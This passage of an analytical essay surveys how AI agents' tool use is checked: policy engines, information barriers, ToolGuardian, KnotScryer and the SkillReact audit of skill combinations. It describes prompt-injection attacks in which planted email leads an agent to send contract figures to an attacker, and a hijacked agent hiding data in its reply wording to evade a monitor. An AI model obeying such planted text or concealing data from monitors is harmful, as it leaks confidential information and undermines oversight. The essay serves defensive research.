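| Policy | Inputs it uses | Result |
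|---|---|---|
| Allow only the action types on this agent's list | A, a | 0 or 1 |
| Require approval before a high-risk agent acts externally | A, P, a | 0 or 1 |
| Restrict external messages after sensitive reads | P, a, Σ | 0 to 1 |
| Keep two groups' confidential data apart | A, P, a, Σ | 0 or 1 |

The table excludes instructions in a model's prompt because they don't prevent any action and so are not policies in this sense.

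The policy on external messages gives each data source a sensitivity level. When the agent tries to send a message, the policy divides the highest level the agent has read so far by the top of the scale. If the revenue document has level 4 out of 5, any later email scores 0.8. The policy therefore checks order, but gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. The leak and the closed-ticket email both score 0.8, and the early email scores 0.

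A policy engine then combines the scores of all its policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That is correct only if the violations are independent, which is doubtful when several policies react to the same sensitive file. The formula can also combine many low scores into a high one. Ten policies that each give an action a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, which might be enough to block the action even though no single policy would have. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that tools to manage it do not yet exist.

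Their goal is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit that the organisation sets. The goal includes useful work because a policy engine could otherwise reach zero violations by blocking everything.

The paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence about how many harmful paths such policies would catch. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company developing a platform of this kind, which the paper uses as its example. Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is. They are not yet probabilities, because nobody has enough records of real violations to check them against.

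### The Chinese Wall policy

The last policy in the table, which keeps confidential data apart, descends from *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, a well-known 1989 paper by David Brewer and Michael Nash. Their policy is for financial firms whose analysts advise competing companies. An analyst who has seen one bank's secrets must not see a rival bank's. Firms now usually call this separation an information barrier.

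Brewer and Nash group each company's files into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a file if each file they have already opened either belongs to the same company or comes from a different conflict class. Suppose there are two banks and two oil companies. A new analyst may open any file. After opening one from Bank A, they can no longer open Bank B's files, but can still choose between the oil companies.

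This check depends on history, so no fixed list of permissions could express it. The analyst starts with access to both banks' files and loses access to one bank's by opening the other's. A check on granted permissions, like Bernstein's, would have to reject every new analyst, because each of them could open both banks' files.

Brewer and Nash saw that secrets can leak between competitors even when nobody opens a forbidden file. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, and another works on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's secrets into a Bank A file, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that anyone who can read one company's unsanitised data, meaning data that still identifies the company, may not write to another company's dataset.

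Under the writing rule, an analyst who has read unsanitised files from a bank and an oil company can write to neither dataset, even to correct a spelling mistake. This is an early example of the choice in the closed-ticket session, where a policy that cannot check what a message contains can stop leaks only by blocking harmless messages too.

Agents face the same problem when they share files or hand tasks to one another. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank's advisory agent that reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help. The trading agent's answer may give the advisory agent information from both sides of the barrier. Neither agent's own path shows a violation, so the policy needs the shared state Σ.

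### ToolGuardian: sources, sinks and earlier calls

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built and tested a system that blocks calls using facts about sources, sinks and order. A source is a call that reads sensitive data, and a sink is a call that can send data out. They wrote the rules in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which an author lists facts and rules, and a program called a solver works out what follows.

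ToolGuardian gathers its facts from a tool's description, its system calls, trial runs against imitation services and, where available, its source code. In one worked example, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits both actions. The solver reaches its decision in this way:

1. The read touches `database_records`, which the policy lists as sensitive, so the read is a source.
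2. The update makes a web request and changes remote data, so it is a sink.
3. The record of the session shows that the read came before the update.
4. The task has no exception that allows sensitive data to leave.
5. The sequence is therefore a risk, and ToolGuardian blocks it.

In simplified form, the rule is:

```
risk :- before(I, J),
        sensitive_read(I),
        external_update(J),
        not task_allows_transfer.
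```

Ravindran and Deochake describe the danger as data flowing from the database to GitHub, but the rule includes no fact about what the update contains, so it would also block an update that only marked a task as finished. ToolGuardian therefore checks the order of actions, although an author can declare an exception for a task that legitimately sends data out.

The researchers tested the system on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and 8 with several steps. They compared the logic rules with an ordinary Python program and with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which received the same facts and a full description of the policy. All three gave the correct decision in every scenario.

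A perfect score means little here because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, as they acknowledge. Their tests with parts of the policy removed are more informative:

| Version of the Python program | Single calls correct | Multi-step cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Without combination rules | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Also without special cases and rules that carry a block to related calls | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 |

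Without the combination rules, the program still judged every individual call correctly but allowed four harmful sequences. AgentCap's tests did not include this comparison. The comparison shows that the other rules could not replace combination rules in these scenarios, but it does not measure how often such sequences arise in real work.

The language model also needed explicit rules. When the researchers gave it the facts without the rules, it judged only 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly, blocking four legitimate ones and allowing one harmful one. The reported scores imply that only six scenarios were legitimate, so it blocked most of them. With so few legitimate scenarios, the tests are weak evidence of how often any version would raise a false alarm.

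ToolGuardian also decides which tools to admit before an agent uses them. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on 16 tools, eight of them malicious versions of real ones. Using descriptions, system calls and trial runs, the logic rules rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. With source code added, the rules rejected seven malicious tools, but they also rejected two harmless tools and restricted the other six.

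### Capability-flow graphs

ToolGuardian looks for a dangerous sequence only after an agent has made a call. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents KnotScryer, a program that looks for possible dangerous sequences in advance. It examines skills, the packages that extend an agent, and graphs how data could pass between them.

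Each skill in the graph has input and output ports. KnotScryer connects an output of one skill to an input of another only if four conditions hold:

- the input accepts that type of data;
- the agent can see the output;
- the agent can supply the input;
- the skills' files contain evidence for the connection.

The visibility conditions matter because the agent itself carries the data from one skill to the next. If a skill writes its results to a private log that the agent never reads, the agent cannot pass them on.

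KnotScryer then searches the graph for paths from protected or untrusted data to a forbidden outlet:

| Policy | Where a path starts | Forbidden outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Private or secret data | Unauthorised network sending |
| Prompt injection | Content from the internet or third parties | The agent's context or its tasks |
| Code execution | Code or commands | A shell or an agent task |
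| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, settings or other stored data |

The search tracks where the data came from and abandons any path that passes through a safeguard, such as a step that removes private details or requests authorisation. KnotScryer then replays each remaining path with an artificial marker in place of the data, to check that the marker reaches the outlet. Finally, a language model, which can reject paths but not add them, judges whether one plausible task could lead an agent along the whole path.

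Li and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills from the ClawHub marketplace, all of which had passed the marketplace's security review, and found 612 dangerous chains. They then attacked each chain in an isolated network, using three agent systems and three language models. They planted content where the first skill would read it, gave the agent a general task, and checked whether it went on to use the last skill. They tried each chain twice with each pairing of agent system and model, and counted the attack as successful if either attempt worked. On average, the attacks succeeded on 79.2% of the chains.

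In one demonstration, an agent had a skill for reading Outlook email and another for sending email to any address. The user asked it to check the inbox and "handle what's needed". One message, supposedly from a business partner, named the sending skill and asked the agent to use it to forward information about an audit. The agent sent contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused.

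In 84 of the 612 chains, a separate scanner from Cisco had also labelled every skill safe. In most of the others, it had flagged at least one skill, so a cautious user might have avoided those chains without any analysis of combinations.

Li and colleagues also compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods, one that matches risk tags between skills and one that connects every pair of compatible ports. With the model GLM-5.1, attacks succeeded on 85.6% of KnotScryer's chains but on only 16.5% and 18.2% of the combinations that the simpler methods proposed. The comparison is uneven because KnotScryer's figure comes from the full collection, while the others come from samples of 500 combinations among 1,062 popular skills.

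On those popular skills, KnotScryer reported 13 chains, and attacks on each one succeeded with at least one agent system. Tag matching proposed 829,462 combinations, and if the 16.5% success rate in the sample holds for the rest, more than 130,000 of them are exploitable. KnotScryer's warnings are therefore more reliable, but it may miss most of the exploitable combinations.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues dropped the requirement that the agent can see a skill's output. KnotScryer then reported 126 chains among the popular skills, and attacks succeeded on 40.0% of them, or about 50. The requirement removes many false alarms but also some real dangers. Li and colleagues say they cannot measure how many dangerous chains KnotScryer misses, because nobody has a complete list of them.

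Before any session begins, KnotScryer examines what could happen, as a check on granted capabilities does. It would give the same warning about the support agent's reading and email tools whether the agent later leaked the figures or only closed the ticket. The warning is most useful to someone deciding which skills to install together.

### What a monitor can enforce

Order checks and data-flow checks differ in a way that better engineering cannot remove. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor sees only the steps so far. It does not know what the program would have done with different data. Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

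1. It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation occurs at a definite point, after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens. A monitor can still fail when the conditions are met, because it may be unable to observe or stop the relevant step.

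One of Schneider's examples is a policy against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. In the first, the program may send messages. When the program reads the file, the monitor moves to the second state and stops any attempt to send. This is the order check that denies the email in the leak. The set check, the Chinese Wall's reading rule and Dogwood's limits on counts and sums also meet the three conditions.

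A policy that every customer must eventually receive a reply has no point at which a violation becomes definite, because the agent might still answer however long the customer has waited. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to extend Dogwood with conditions about what must eventually happen. Denying tool calls cannot enforce such a condition, because it cannot make an agent write a reply. A policy engine could still set a deadline and alert someone if it passes without a reply.

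Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose a planted instruction tells the support agent to hide one fact about the revenue figures in the wording of its reply:

| | If revenue rose | If revenue fell |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | "Your ticket is closed." | "Your ticket is closed." |
| Hijacked agent | "Your ticket is closed." | "Your ticket has been closed." |

If revenue rose, both agents read the same document and send the same email, so a monitor records identical tool calls for both. But the hijacked agent has told the attacker that revenue rose, because it would have sent a different email if revenue had fallen. The monitor can't detect this from one run, since the other email would appear only in a run where revenue fell.

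A strict information-flow policy forbids private data from affecting what outsiders see. Testing this requires comparing runs in which only the private data differs. A language model makes the comparison harder, because its wording can vary even when the data does not. The tester would have to run the agent many times with each version of the private data and compare how often each wording appears.

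Schneider's monitors stop a program completely, while a policy engine usually denies one call and lets the agent continue. This is less disruptive, but the engine still checks only one run. Analysing a program before it runs can avoid this limit by considering many possible runs together. KnotScryer is an attempt to do this for skills. The results can be no more reliable than the analysis's description of what the agent might do.

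A policy engine can still prevent this leak by enforcing a stricter policy that does meet Schneider's conditions, such as denying every email, whatever its wording, after the agent has read the figures. But then the honest agent cannot tell the customer that the ticket is closed.

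## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

A set check or an order check blocks only the combinations that a policy author has listed. Some combinations are hard to list because the harm takes several steps. Suppose a company's agent can read private files and write to a shared folder, and the company's website publishes everything in that folder. The agent can then put a private file on the public web, even though neither permission appears to send anything outside the company. A rule against combining "private data" with "external communication" would not block this unless someone had labelled the tool that writes to the folder "external communication".

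*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a way to calculate such indirect dangers and proves that checking each part separately cannot rule them out.

### Composition rules and closure

A composition rule names a set of capabilities that together yield a new one. Spera uses "capability" for anything a system can do, including results that no single tool provides. Two rules describe the shared folder:

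1. {write to the folder} → publish on the website
2. {read private files, publish on the website} → disclose private data

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is every capability an agent can reach from A. To find it, start with A, add the result of every rule whose conditions are all in the set, and repeat until no rule adds anything new. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability. Here the company forbids only "disclose private data".

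| Starting capabilities | Added by rule 1 | Added by rule 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files | Nothing | Nothing | Safe |
| Write to the folder | Publish on the website | Nothing | Safe |
| Both | Publish on the website | Disclose private data | Unsafe |

The set checks in Omnigent and AgentCap are a simple case of this. Each forbidden combination is a composition rule that leads directly to harm. Computing the closure also finds harms that take several rules to reach.

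Spera's theorem is that safety is not preserved under union, so two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe one. One example is enough to prove this. It has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → f.

- Let A = {u₁}. The rule also needs u₂, so cl(A) = {u₁} and A is safe.
- Let B = {u₂}. The rule also needs u₁, so cl(B) = {u₂} and B is safe.
- A ∪ B = {u₁, u₂} meets both conditions, so cl(A ∪ B) = {u₁, u₂, f}. The union is unsafe.

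The example needs a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, a forbidden capability could be traced back, one rule at a time, to a single starting capability. That capability would belong to A or B, so one of them would already be unsafe on its own.

A and B can be tools of one agent or of different agents. If one agent reads private files, another writes to the folder, and the two can exchange messages, they can disclose a file that neither could disclose alone. Spera pools the capabilities of such a group and computes one closure. Pooling overstates the danger if the agents cannot pass anything to each other.

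### What a review of the parts can establish

A safe whole does guarantee safe parts, because a smaller set of capabilities can never reach more than a larger set that contains it. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes the same point about agent skills, and adds that reviewing two skills separately misses the arrangements of capabilities that are possible only when an agent has both. These can far outnumber the arrangements within each skill. Suppose each skill has two capabilities, and an arrangement is one or more different capabilities in a particular order. Each skill has four arrangements, but the four capabilities together have 64, so separate reviews would miss 56.

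A stricter test of each part can make the whole safe, so Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot fix the problem is too strong. A company could choose one safe set of capabilities, M, and approve only agents whose capabilities all belong to M. Any combination of these agents has only capabilities in M, so the group is safe. For the shared folder, M could include writing to the folder but not reading private files. No agent in the group could then read private files, even one that never publishes anything.

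### Dangers that need three capabilities

Spera writes that the problem cannot arise in "pairwise" graphs. These are diagrams in which each arrow leads from one capability to one other, so every rule has a single condition. A table of forbidden pairs differs from these graphs and can handle the original shared-folder example just by forbidding the combination of reading private files and writing to the folder.

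A table of pairs fails when a danger needs three capabilities. Suppose the website publishes the folder only after someone turns publication on, and until then only staff who are allowed to see the private files can open the folder. An agent that can read the private files, write to the folder and turn publication on could make those files public, but no two of these capabilities would be enough.

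| What the agent can do | Worst result |
|---|---|
| Read private files, write to the folder | It copies a private file to a folder that only authorised staff can open |
| Read private files, switch on publication | It publishes the folder, but cannot put a private file there |
| Write to the folder, switch on publication | It publishes text that contains nothing private |
| All three | It publishes a private file |

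To allow the three harmless combinations, a table of rules about pairs of capabilities must permit all three pairs, so it cannot also forbid using all three capabilities together. Forbidding any pair would block harmless work, as happens when AgentCap converts a rule about three groups into rules about pairs.

A table of forbidden pairs could block this three-way combination if the policy's author created a label for "can read private files and write to the folder", then forbade that label together with "switch on publication". But the policy engine would have to add the label whenever an agent has both capabilities, which takes a composition rule with two conditions. The table would work only because another part of the system already handles the combination.

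### Computing a closure

A program can compute a closure quickly. It keeps a count of each rule's unmet conditions. When the program adds a capability to the set, it lowers the count of every rule that needs that capability. When a rule's count reaches zero, the program adds that rule's result to the set.

The program processes each capability once and lowers a rule's count at most once per condition. With n capabilities and m rules of up to k conditions each, the running time is therefore O(n + mk), meaning it grows at most in proportion to n + mk. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of three conditions each would need roughly 16,000 basic steps, which is trivial for a computer.

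In Spera's own example, a system with 12 capabilities and eight rules books a trip to Paris. It starts with only two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the user's profile. The closure reaches all 12 in five rounds. The last capability added is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance together.

Before connecting a new tool, a deployer could use the same calculation by adding the tool's capabilities to those the agent already has, computing the closure, and checking it for anything forbidden. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that composition rules are equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language. Existing methods for updating query results can therefore update a closure when the rules change, without recomputing it from scratch.

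### Minimal unsafe sets

A policy engine could compute a closure before every tool call. Alternatively, an author could work out all the dangerous combinations in advance. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one of its members makes it safe. In the original shared-folder example, there are three:

- {read private files, write to the folder};
- {read private files, publish on the website};
- {disclose private data}, which matters if one tool can do this by itself.

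A set of capabilities is unsafe if and only if it contains a minimal unsafe set, so the minimal unsafe sets are the only combinations a set check has to list. Spera recommends computing this list once, before deployment, so that later checks only have to compare an agent's capabilities with it.

The list of minimal unsafe sets can be very long. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and an agent could perform each step with either of two capabilities. Only 41 composition rules are needed to describe this attack, two for each step and one for the whole attack. But each minimal unsafe set contains one of the two capabilities for every step, so there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, such sets. Computing a closure at each call avoids storing them.

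Spera describes a different difficulty, claiming that deciding whether one given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if a computer can quickly check a proof of any "no" answer. The coNP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method for answering any of them.

The argument has two parts. First, a "no" is easy to prove, either by showing that the set is safe or by naming a member whose removal leaves it unsafe. Second, Spera shows that the question is at least as hard as recognising a minimal transversal, and says that this problem is coNP-complete. A transversal is a set that shares at least one member with every group in a collection. It is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a transversal.

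The first part is correct, but the claim as a whole conflicts with the paper's own definition, which gives a fast test. The test is to compute the closure of the set, then compute it again with each member removed in turn. The set is minimally unsafe if the first closure contains something forbidden and none of the others does. For a set of 20 capabilities, this takes 21 closures. The claim could therefore be true only if every problem in coNP had a fast solution, which would mean P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that.

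The mistake appears to be in the second part, because recognising a minimal transversal is also easy. *Counting Minimal Transversals of β-Acyclic Hypergraphs* (2018) gives a simple test: each member of the transversal must be in a group that contains no other member of the transversal. But deciding whether a given set is part of some minimal transversal is hard (NP-complete), according to *Conformal Hypergraphs* (2023).

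Spera repeats the claim in the Datalog paper, but it is too pessimistic. An author who knows the composition rules can quickly check whether a forbidden combination includes a capability that it doesn't need. The theorem about unions does not depend on the claim.

### Joint dependencies in 900 recorded tasks

Spera also measured how often real tasks involve rules with several conditions, using 900 trajectories (records of the tool calls in a task) from two public benchmarks. A trajectory had a joint dependency if some step required two or more capabilities together.

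| Benchmark | Trajectories with a joint dependency | Source of the dependency labels |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 47.4% | A program inferred them from the tool calls |
| TaskBench DAG | 36.5% | The benchmark supplied them |
| Both | 42.6% | |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined figure is 39.4% to 45.8%. If these tasks are typical, a model in which each capability depends on only one other would misrepresent a large share of ordinary agent work.

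The 42.6% of tasks with joint dependencies include harmless ones, such as a hotel booking that needs both a date and a payment method. Spera did not count how many of the dependencies led to anything forbidden, so we would need a separate measurement to know how often real skills combine dangerously.

The ToolBench figure is also uncertain. Two people labelled 50 sampled trajectories by hand and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Spera does not report how often the program's labels matched theirs, and acknowledges that the program may systematically count too many dependencies or too few. The paper introduces four benchmarks but lists the results for two of them, AgentBench and Gorilla, as pending.

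A second experiment compared planners that decide when to start each step of a task. When steps finished at different times, an ordinary workflow planner started a step before all its requirements were ready in 38.2% of cases with a joint dependency. The planner that used composition rules never did so, but its design guarantees this result. Starting a step too early is also a scheduling mistake, which is different from reaching a forbidden capability.

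### Objections to the model

Spera claims the first formal proof that safe parts can form an unsafe whole when capabilities depend on each other jointly, but acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew the underlying pattern. A composition rule is a Horn clause, a statement of the form "if a and b, then c", and the standard results on deriving consequences from such clauses date from the 1970s. In the Datalog paper, Spera adds that safe parts can form an unsafe whole in any system with rules of this kind.

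*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), the paper on SkillReact, traces the history of this problem in security research. McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy non-interference, the strict information-flow policy under which private data may not affect what outsiders see, but violate it when connected. On Android, a program called COVERT looked for permissions that leak from one app to another, and MR-Droid later analysed about 13 million pairs of apps. Spera's contribution is to apply existing mathematics and this known security problem to AI agents.

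The model also assumes that once a rule has produced a capability, the agent keeps it and nothing uses it up. Suppose an agent's permission to write to the shared folder expires before its permission to read private files begins. The agent can never copy a private file there, but the closure of the two permissions still contains "disclose private data". The assumption is more reasonable when the read permission comes first, because the agent may remember a file after losing access to it.

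Another limitation is that adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. If an agent gains a tool that removes private details from every file before publication, its closure still contains "disclose private data". KnotScryer abandons a path that passes through such a safeguard, and ToolGuardian lets an author declare exceptions for particular tasks, but closure alone allows neither.

The calculation also depends on a complete list of composition rules. If nobody records that the website publishes the shared folder, rule 1 is missing and the agent with both permissions appears safe. Missing rules are one reason written policies fail to block some dangerous combinations.

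Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and states that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods for verifying safety by computing closures. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in their adoption. A provisional application is not a granted patent, and much of the method is standard.

### When no algorithm can decide

Computing a closure always gives a definite answer because the lists of capabilities and rules are fixed. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked a similar question about systems that can grow. They represented a computer's permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, user or program. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own".

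Commands change the table. For example, if Sam owns a file, a command can let Sam give Joe the right to read it. A command can require several rights at once before it runs, so this model already had rules with joint conditions. The command then performs one or more basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a user, program or file.

Harrison and colleagues wanted to know whether a right can leak, meaning that some series of commands could put it in a cell that did not contain it. An owner might ask this before sharing a file. They proved that the question is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited memory tape, and builds a permission system that imitates it:

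1. Each user represents one cell of the tape, and "own" rights link each user to the next.
2. The rights that a user has over itself record the symbol in that cell. One user also has a right that records the machine's current state and position.
3. Each command imitates a move of the machine by deleting some rights and adding others. If the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates another user.
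4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every permission system whether a right will leak.

Some restrictions make the question decidable:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
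| Each command performs only one basic operation | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete if the commands are part of the question |
| No command can create anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and they probably take exponential time. The one-operation restriction is also too severe for practical use, since creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. A well-chosen design can do much better. Matt Bishop notes in the *Foundational Results* chapter of his textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in the same year for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

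Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the 1976 proof about commands with one operation. The proof ignored deletions, which can matter because deleting a right and then restoring it counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. They corrected the proof, and the result still holds.

If commands can neither create nor delete anything, the question is much easier to answer. Each possible entry in the matrix can be treated as a capability, and each possible use of a command as a composition rule. Ten agents, 1,000 files and three kinds of right would give 30,000 capabilities. A program could then find every possible leak by computing a closure.

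Real agents do create things, however. An agent with a shell can write a new program and run it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove results for such agents that resemble those from 1976. They count a program as dangerous if it behaves like a known dangerous program, however its code is written. They describe an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program and input.

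Limits on an agent's context, the values it handles and its running time make the question decidable, but not easy. In the worst case, a tester who can only observe the agent's choices has to try every context. If a context has 20 entries with ten possible values each, that means 10²⁰ contexts. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for a tester who can read the agent's full description.

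These results concern the hardest cases, and the agents in the proofs are artificial. Harrison and colleagues point out that undecidability does not stop anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. A company can make its system easier to analyze by giving the agent a fixed set of narrow tools and writing rules for how their capabilities combine. If the company then adds a shell, the agent can create programs that none of those rules describe, so the closure no longer covers everything the agent can do.

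## How often a forbidden combination is a real danger

Spera's theorem shows that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often they do. *When Safe Skills Collide* estimates this for skills on ClawHub, the marketplace that Li and colleagues searched with KnotScryer. The paper's system, SkillReact, labels each skill and checks every pair of skills against a list of forbidden combinations. A person then audited a sample of the results. The paper also reports a test of whether language models would carry out one of the combinations.

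### From 1,520 skills to 47,075 flagged pairs

The researchers tried to download 5,128 skills and obtained 1,520. They later retried 286 of the failed downloads and could retrieve 269, which suggests that faults in their software caused many of the failures. The sample is still a small part of one marketplace, ClawHub, which offered 18,412 skills in March 2026 (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, *Context Matters*, 2026).

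SkillReact uses eight capability labels:

- reading files and writing files;
- outbound and inbound network access;
- reading environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords;
- starting other programs;
- accessing credentials;
- collecting information about the computer.

A program assigns the labels by searching each skill's code and written instructions for fixed text patterns. A skill gets the "network out" label if its code contains a web address or its instructions contain the phrase "call an API".

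The researchers wrote ten rules, each forbidding a combination of two or three labels. The last column of this table comes from the audit of 20 matches per rule.

| Forbidden combination | Labels | Pairs flagged | Valid, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | read files, network out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | read environment, network out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | credentials, network out | 13,568 | 5 |
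| Lethal trifecta | credentials, read files, network out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | system information, network out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | read environment, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | network out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | credentials, network out, start programs | 779 | 2 |
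| Reverse shell | network in, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The "lethal trifecta" rule here differs from Willison's because the vocabulary has no label for untrusted input. The rule instead combines two kinds of access to private data with network access.

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a rule on their own. The researchers set these aside because a check on single skills would already catch them. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because their combined labels matched at least one rule. Many pairs matched several rules, so there were 78,878 matches, or about 1.7 per flagged pair.

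The researchers treat 22.25% as an upper limit on the share of dangerous pairs, which is right only if the text patterns find every capability and the rules cover every danger. The audit included only flagged pairs, so it measures false alarms but not missed dangers.

### The audit of 200 matches

Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, first judged each of the 200 matches, and then a human auditor made the final decision. A match counted as valid if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible. The auditor could reject a match because a label was wrong, an error that better labeling would fix. The auditor could also reject a match with correct labels if no plausible use of the two skills would cause the harm, and avoiding that error requires a narrower rule.

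The auditor found 39 valid matches. Some rules match far more often than others, so the researchers weighted each rule's result by its share of the 78,878 matches. They estimated that 18.2% of all matches, or roughly 14,400, are valid (95% confidence interval: 11.3% to 27.4%).

The two models agreed on 159 of the 200 matches, and the auditor upheld all 159 shared verdicts. The models may be reliable when they agree, or their verdicts may have influenced the auditor, who saw both before deciding. There was no second auditor to compare with.

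### Why the figure for pairs needs an assumption

The audit measured matches, but someone choosing which skills to install wants to know how many pairs are dangerous. That number depends on how the valid matches are spread among the pairs.

Take 100 flagged pairs with 168 matches between them. If 18.2% of the matches are valid, there are about 31 valid matches.

- If each valid match belongs to a different pair, 31 of the 100 pairs are dangerous. That would be 6.78% of all 211,575 pairs.
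- If all the matches of a pair are either valid or invalid together, and pairs with many matches are no more likely to be valid, about 18 of the 100 pairs are dangerous. That would be 4.05% of all pairs.
- If the valid matches cluster in pairs with three or more matches, about ten or fewer of the 100 pairs are dangerous, which would be roughly 2% of all pairs.

The researchers estimate the figure for pairs at 4.05% and say this requires an assumption like the second one. They acknowledge that the real figure could be lower, because every pair that matches the lethal trifecta rule also matches the rules on data exfiltration and credential theft. Someone would have to audit every match of each sampled pair to settle this.

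### Labels that barely agree with a second opinion

To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 of the skills again and compared its answers with those of the text patterns. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each apply a label to half of the skills. They would agree on about 50% by chance. If they agree on 60%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

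Agreement between labellers was low, with an average kappa of 0.17 across the eight labels. A different labeller would therefore have flagged a different set of pairs, though the low agreement doesn't show which labeller was wrong.

Some labels have more errors than others. "Network out" had the best kappa, 0.50, and removing it reduced the share of flagged pairs the most, by 92%. Removing "read files" had the second-largest effect, a 44% reduction, but that label's kappa was only 0.03, which means it agreed with the second opinion about as often as chance would predict. The data exfiltration rule, which flagged the most pairs, needs both labels.

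Some of the errors come from searching written instructions for keywords. A skill with the text "no API keys needed" can be labeled as accessing credentials. About 9% of the matching text was within 40 characters of a negative word such as "no", and the share was 26% for the "start programs" label. Scanners that examine single skills make similar mistakes. *SkillGate* (2026), which presents a competing scanner, reports that two other scanners flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of 1,500 harmless skill files because they matched security terms in the documentation.

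### Three rules that added nothing

When the researchers removed the rules for the lethal trifecta, lateral movement and droppers one at a time, the number of flagged pairs stayed the same. Each of these rules needs three labels, and another rule already forbids two of the three together. For example, every dropper combination includes "write files" and "start programs", which the persistent backdoor rule forbids. A rule writer can find this redundancy without any data by checking whether one forbidden set contains another.

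Redundant rules can still be useful as descriptions, since a reviewer learns more about the likely attack from "dropper" than from "persistent backdoor". But they produced 8,572 of the 78,878 matches, and each of those 8,572 is a second or third warning about a pair that another rule had already flagged.

The seven remaining rules each forbid a pair of labels, so checking groups of three skills would find no violations that checks on single skills and pairs had missed. If a group has both labels of a forbidden pair, either one skill has both or two skills supply one each. The researchers examined only pairs of skills and list this as a limit of the study, since larger sets could contain further combinations. Larger sets could pose further real dangers, but a study of dangers that need three skills would have to start with different rules.

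The data exfiltration rule has the opposite problem. It adds many warnings but is usually wrong. It matched 72% of the flagged pairs, and removing it would reduce the share of all pairs flagged from 22.25% to 12.46%. But the auditor found it valid in only 2 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 32%, though a low rate is unsurprising because reading a file and using the network are both so common. If the audited rates hold, the environment exfiltration rule flagged more real dangers (about 4,450, compared with 3,370) with roughly half as many warnings.

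It would be better to narrow the data exfiltration rule than to delete it, since thousands of its warnings are probably valid. Splitting "read files" as Wu and colleagues do would limit the rule to skills that read sensitive files and exempt those that read only a project's own files. The rule would then miss secrets stored in ordinary files.

### Reviewing 100 warnings

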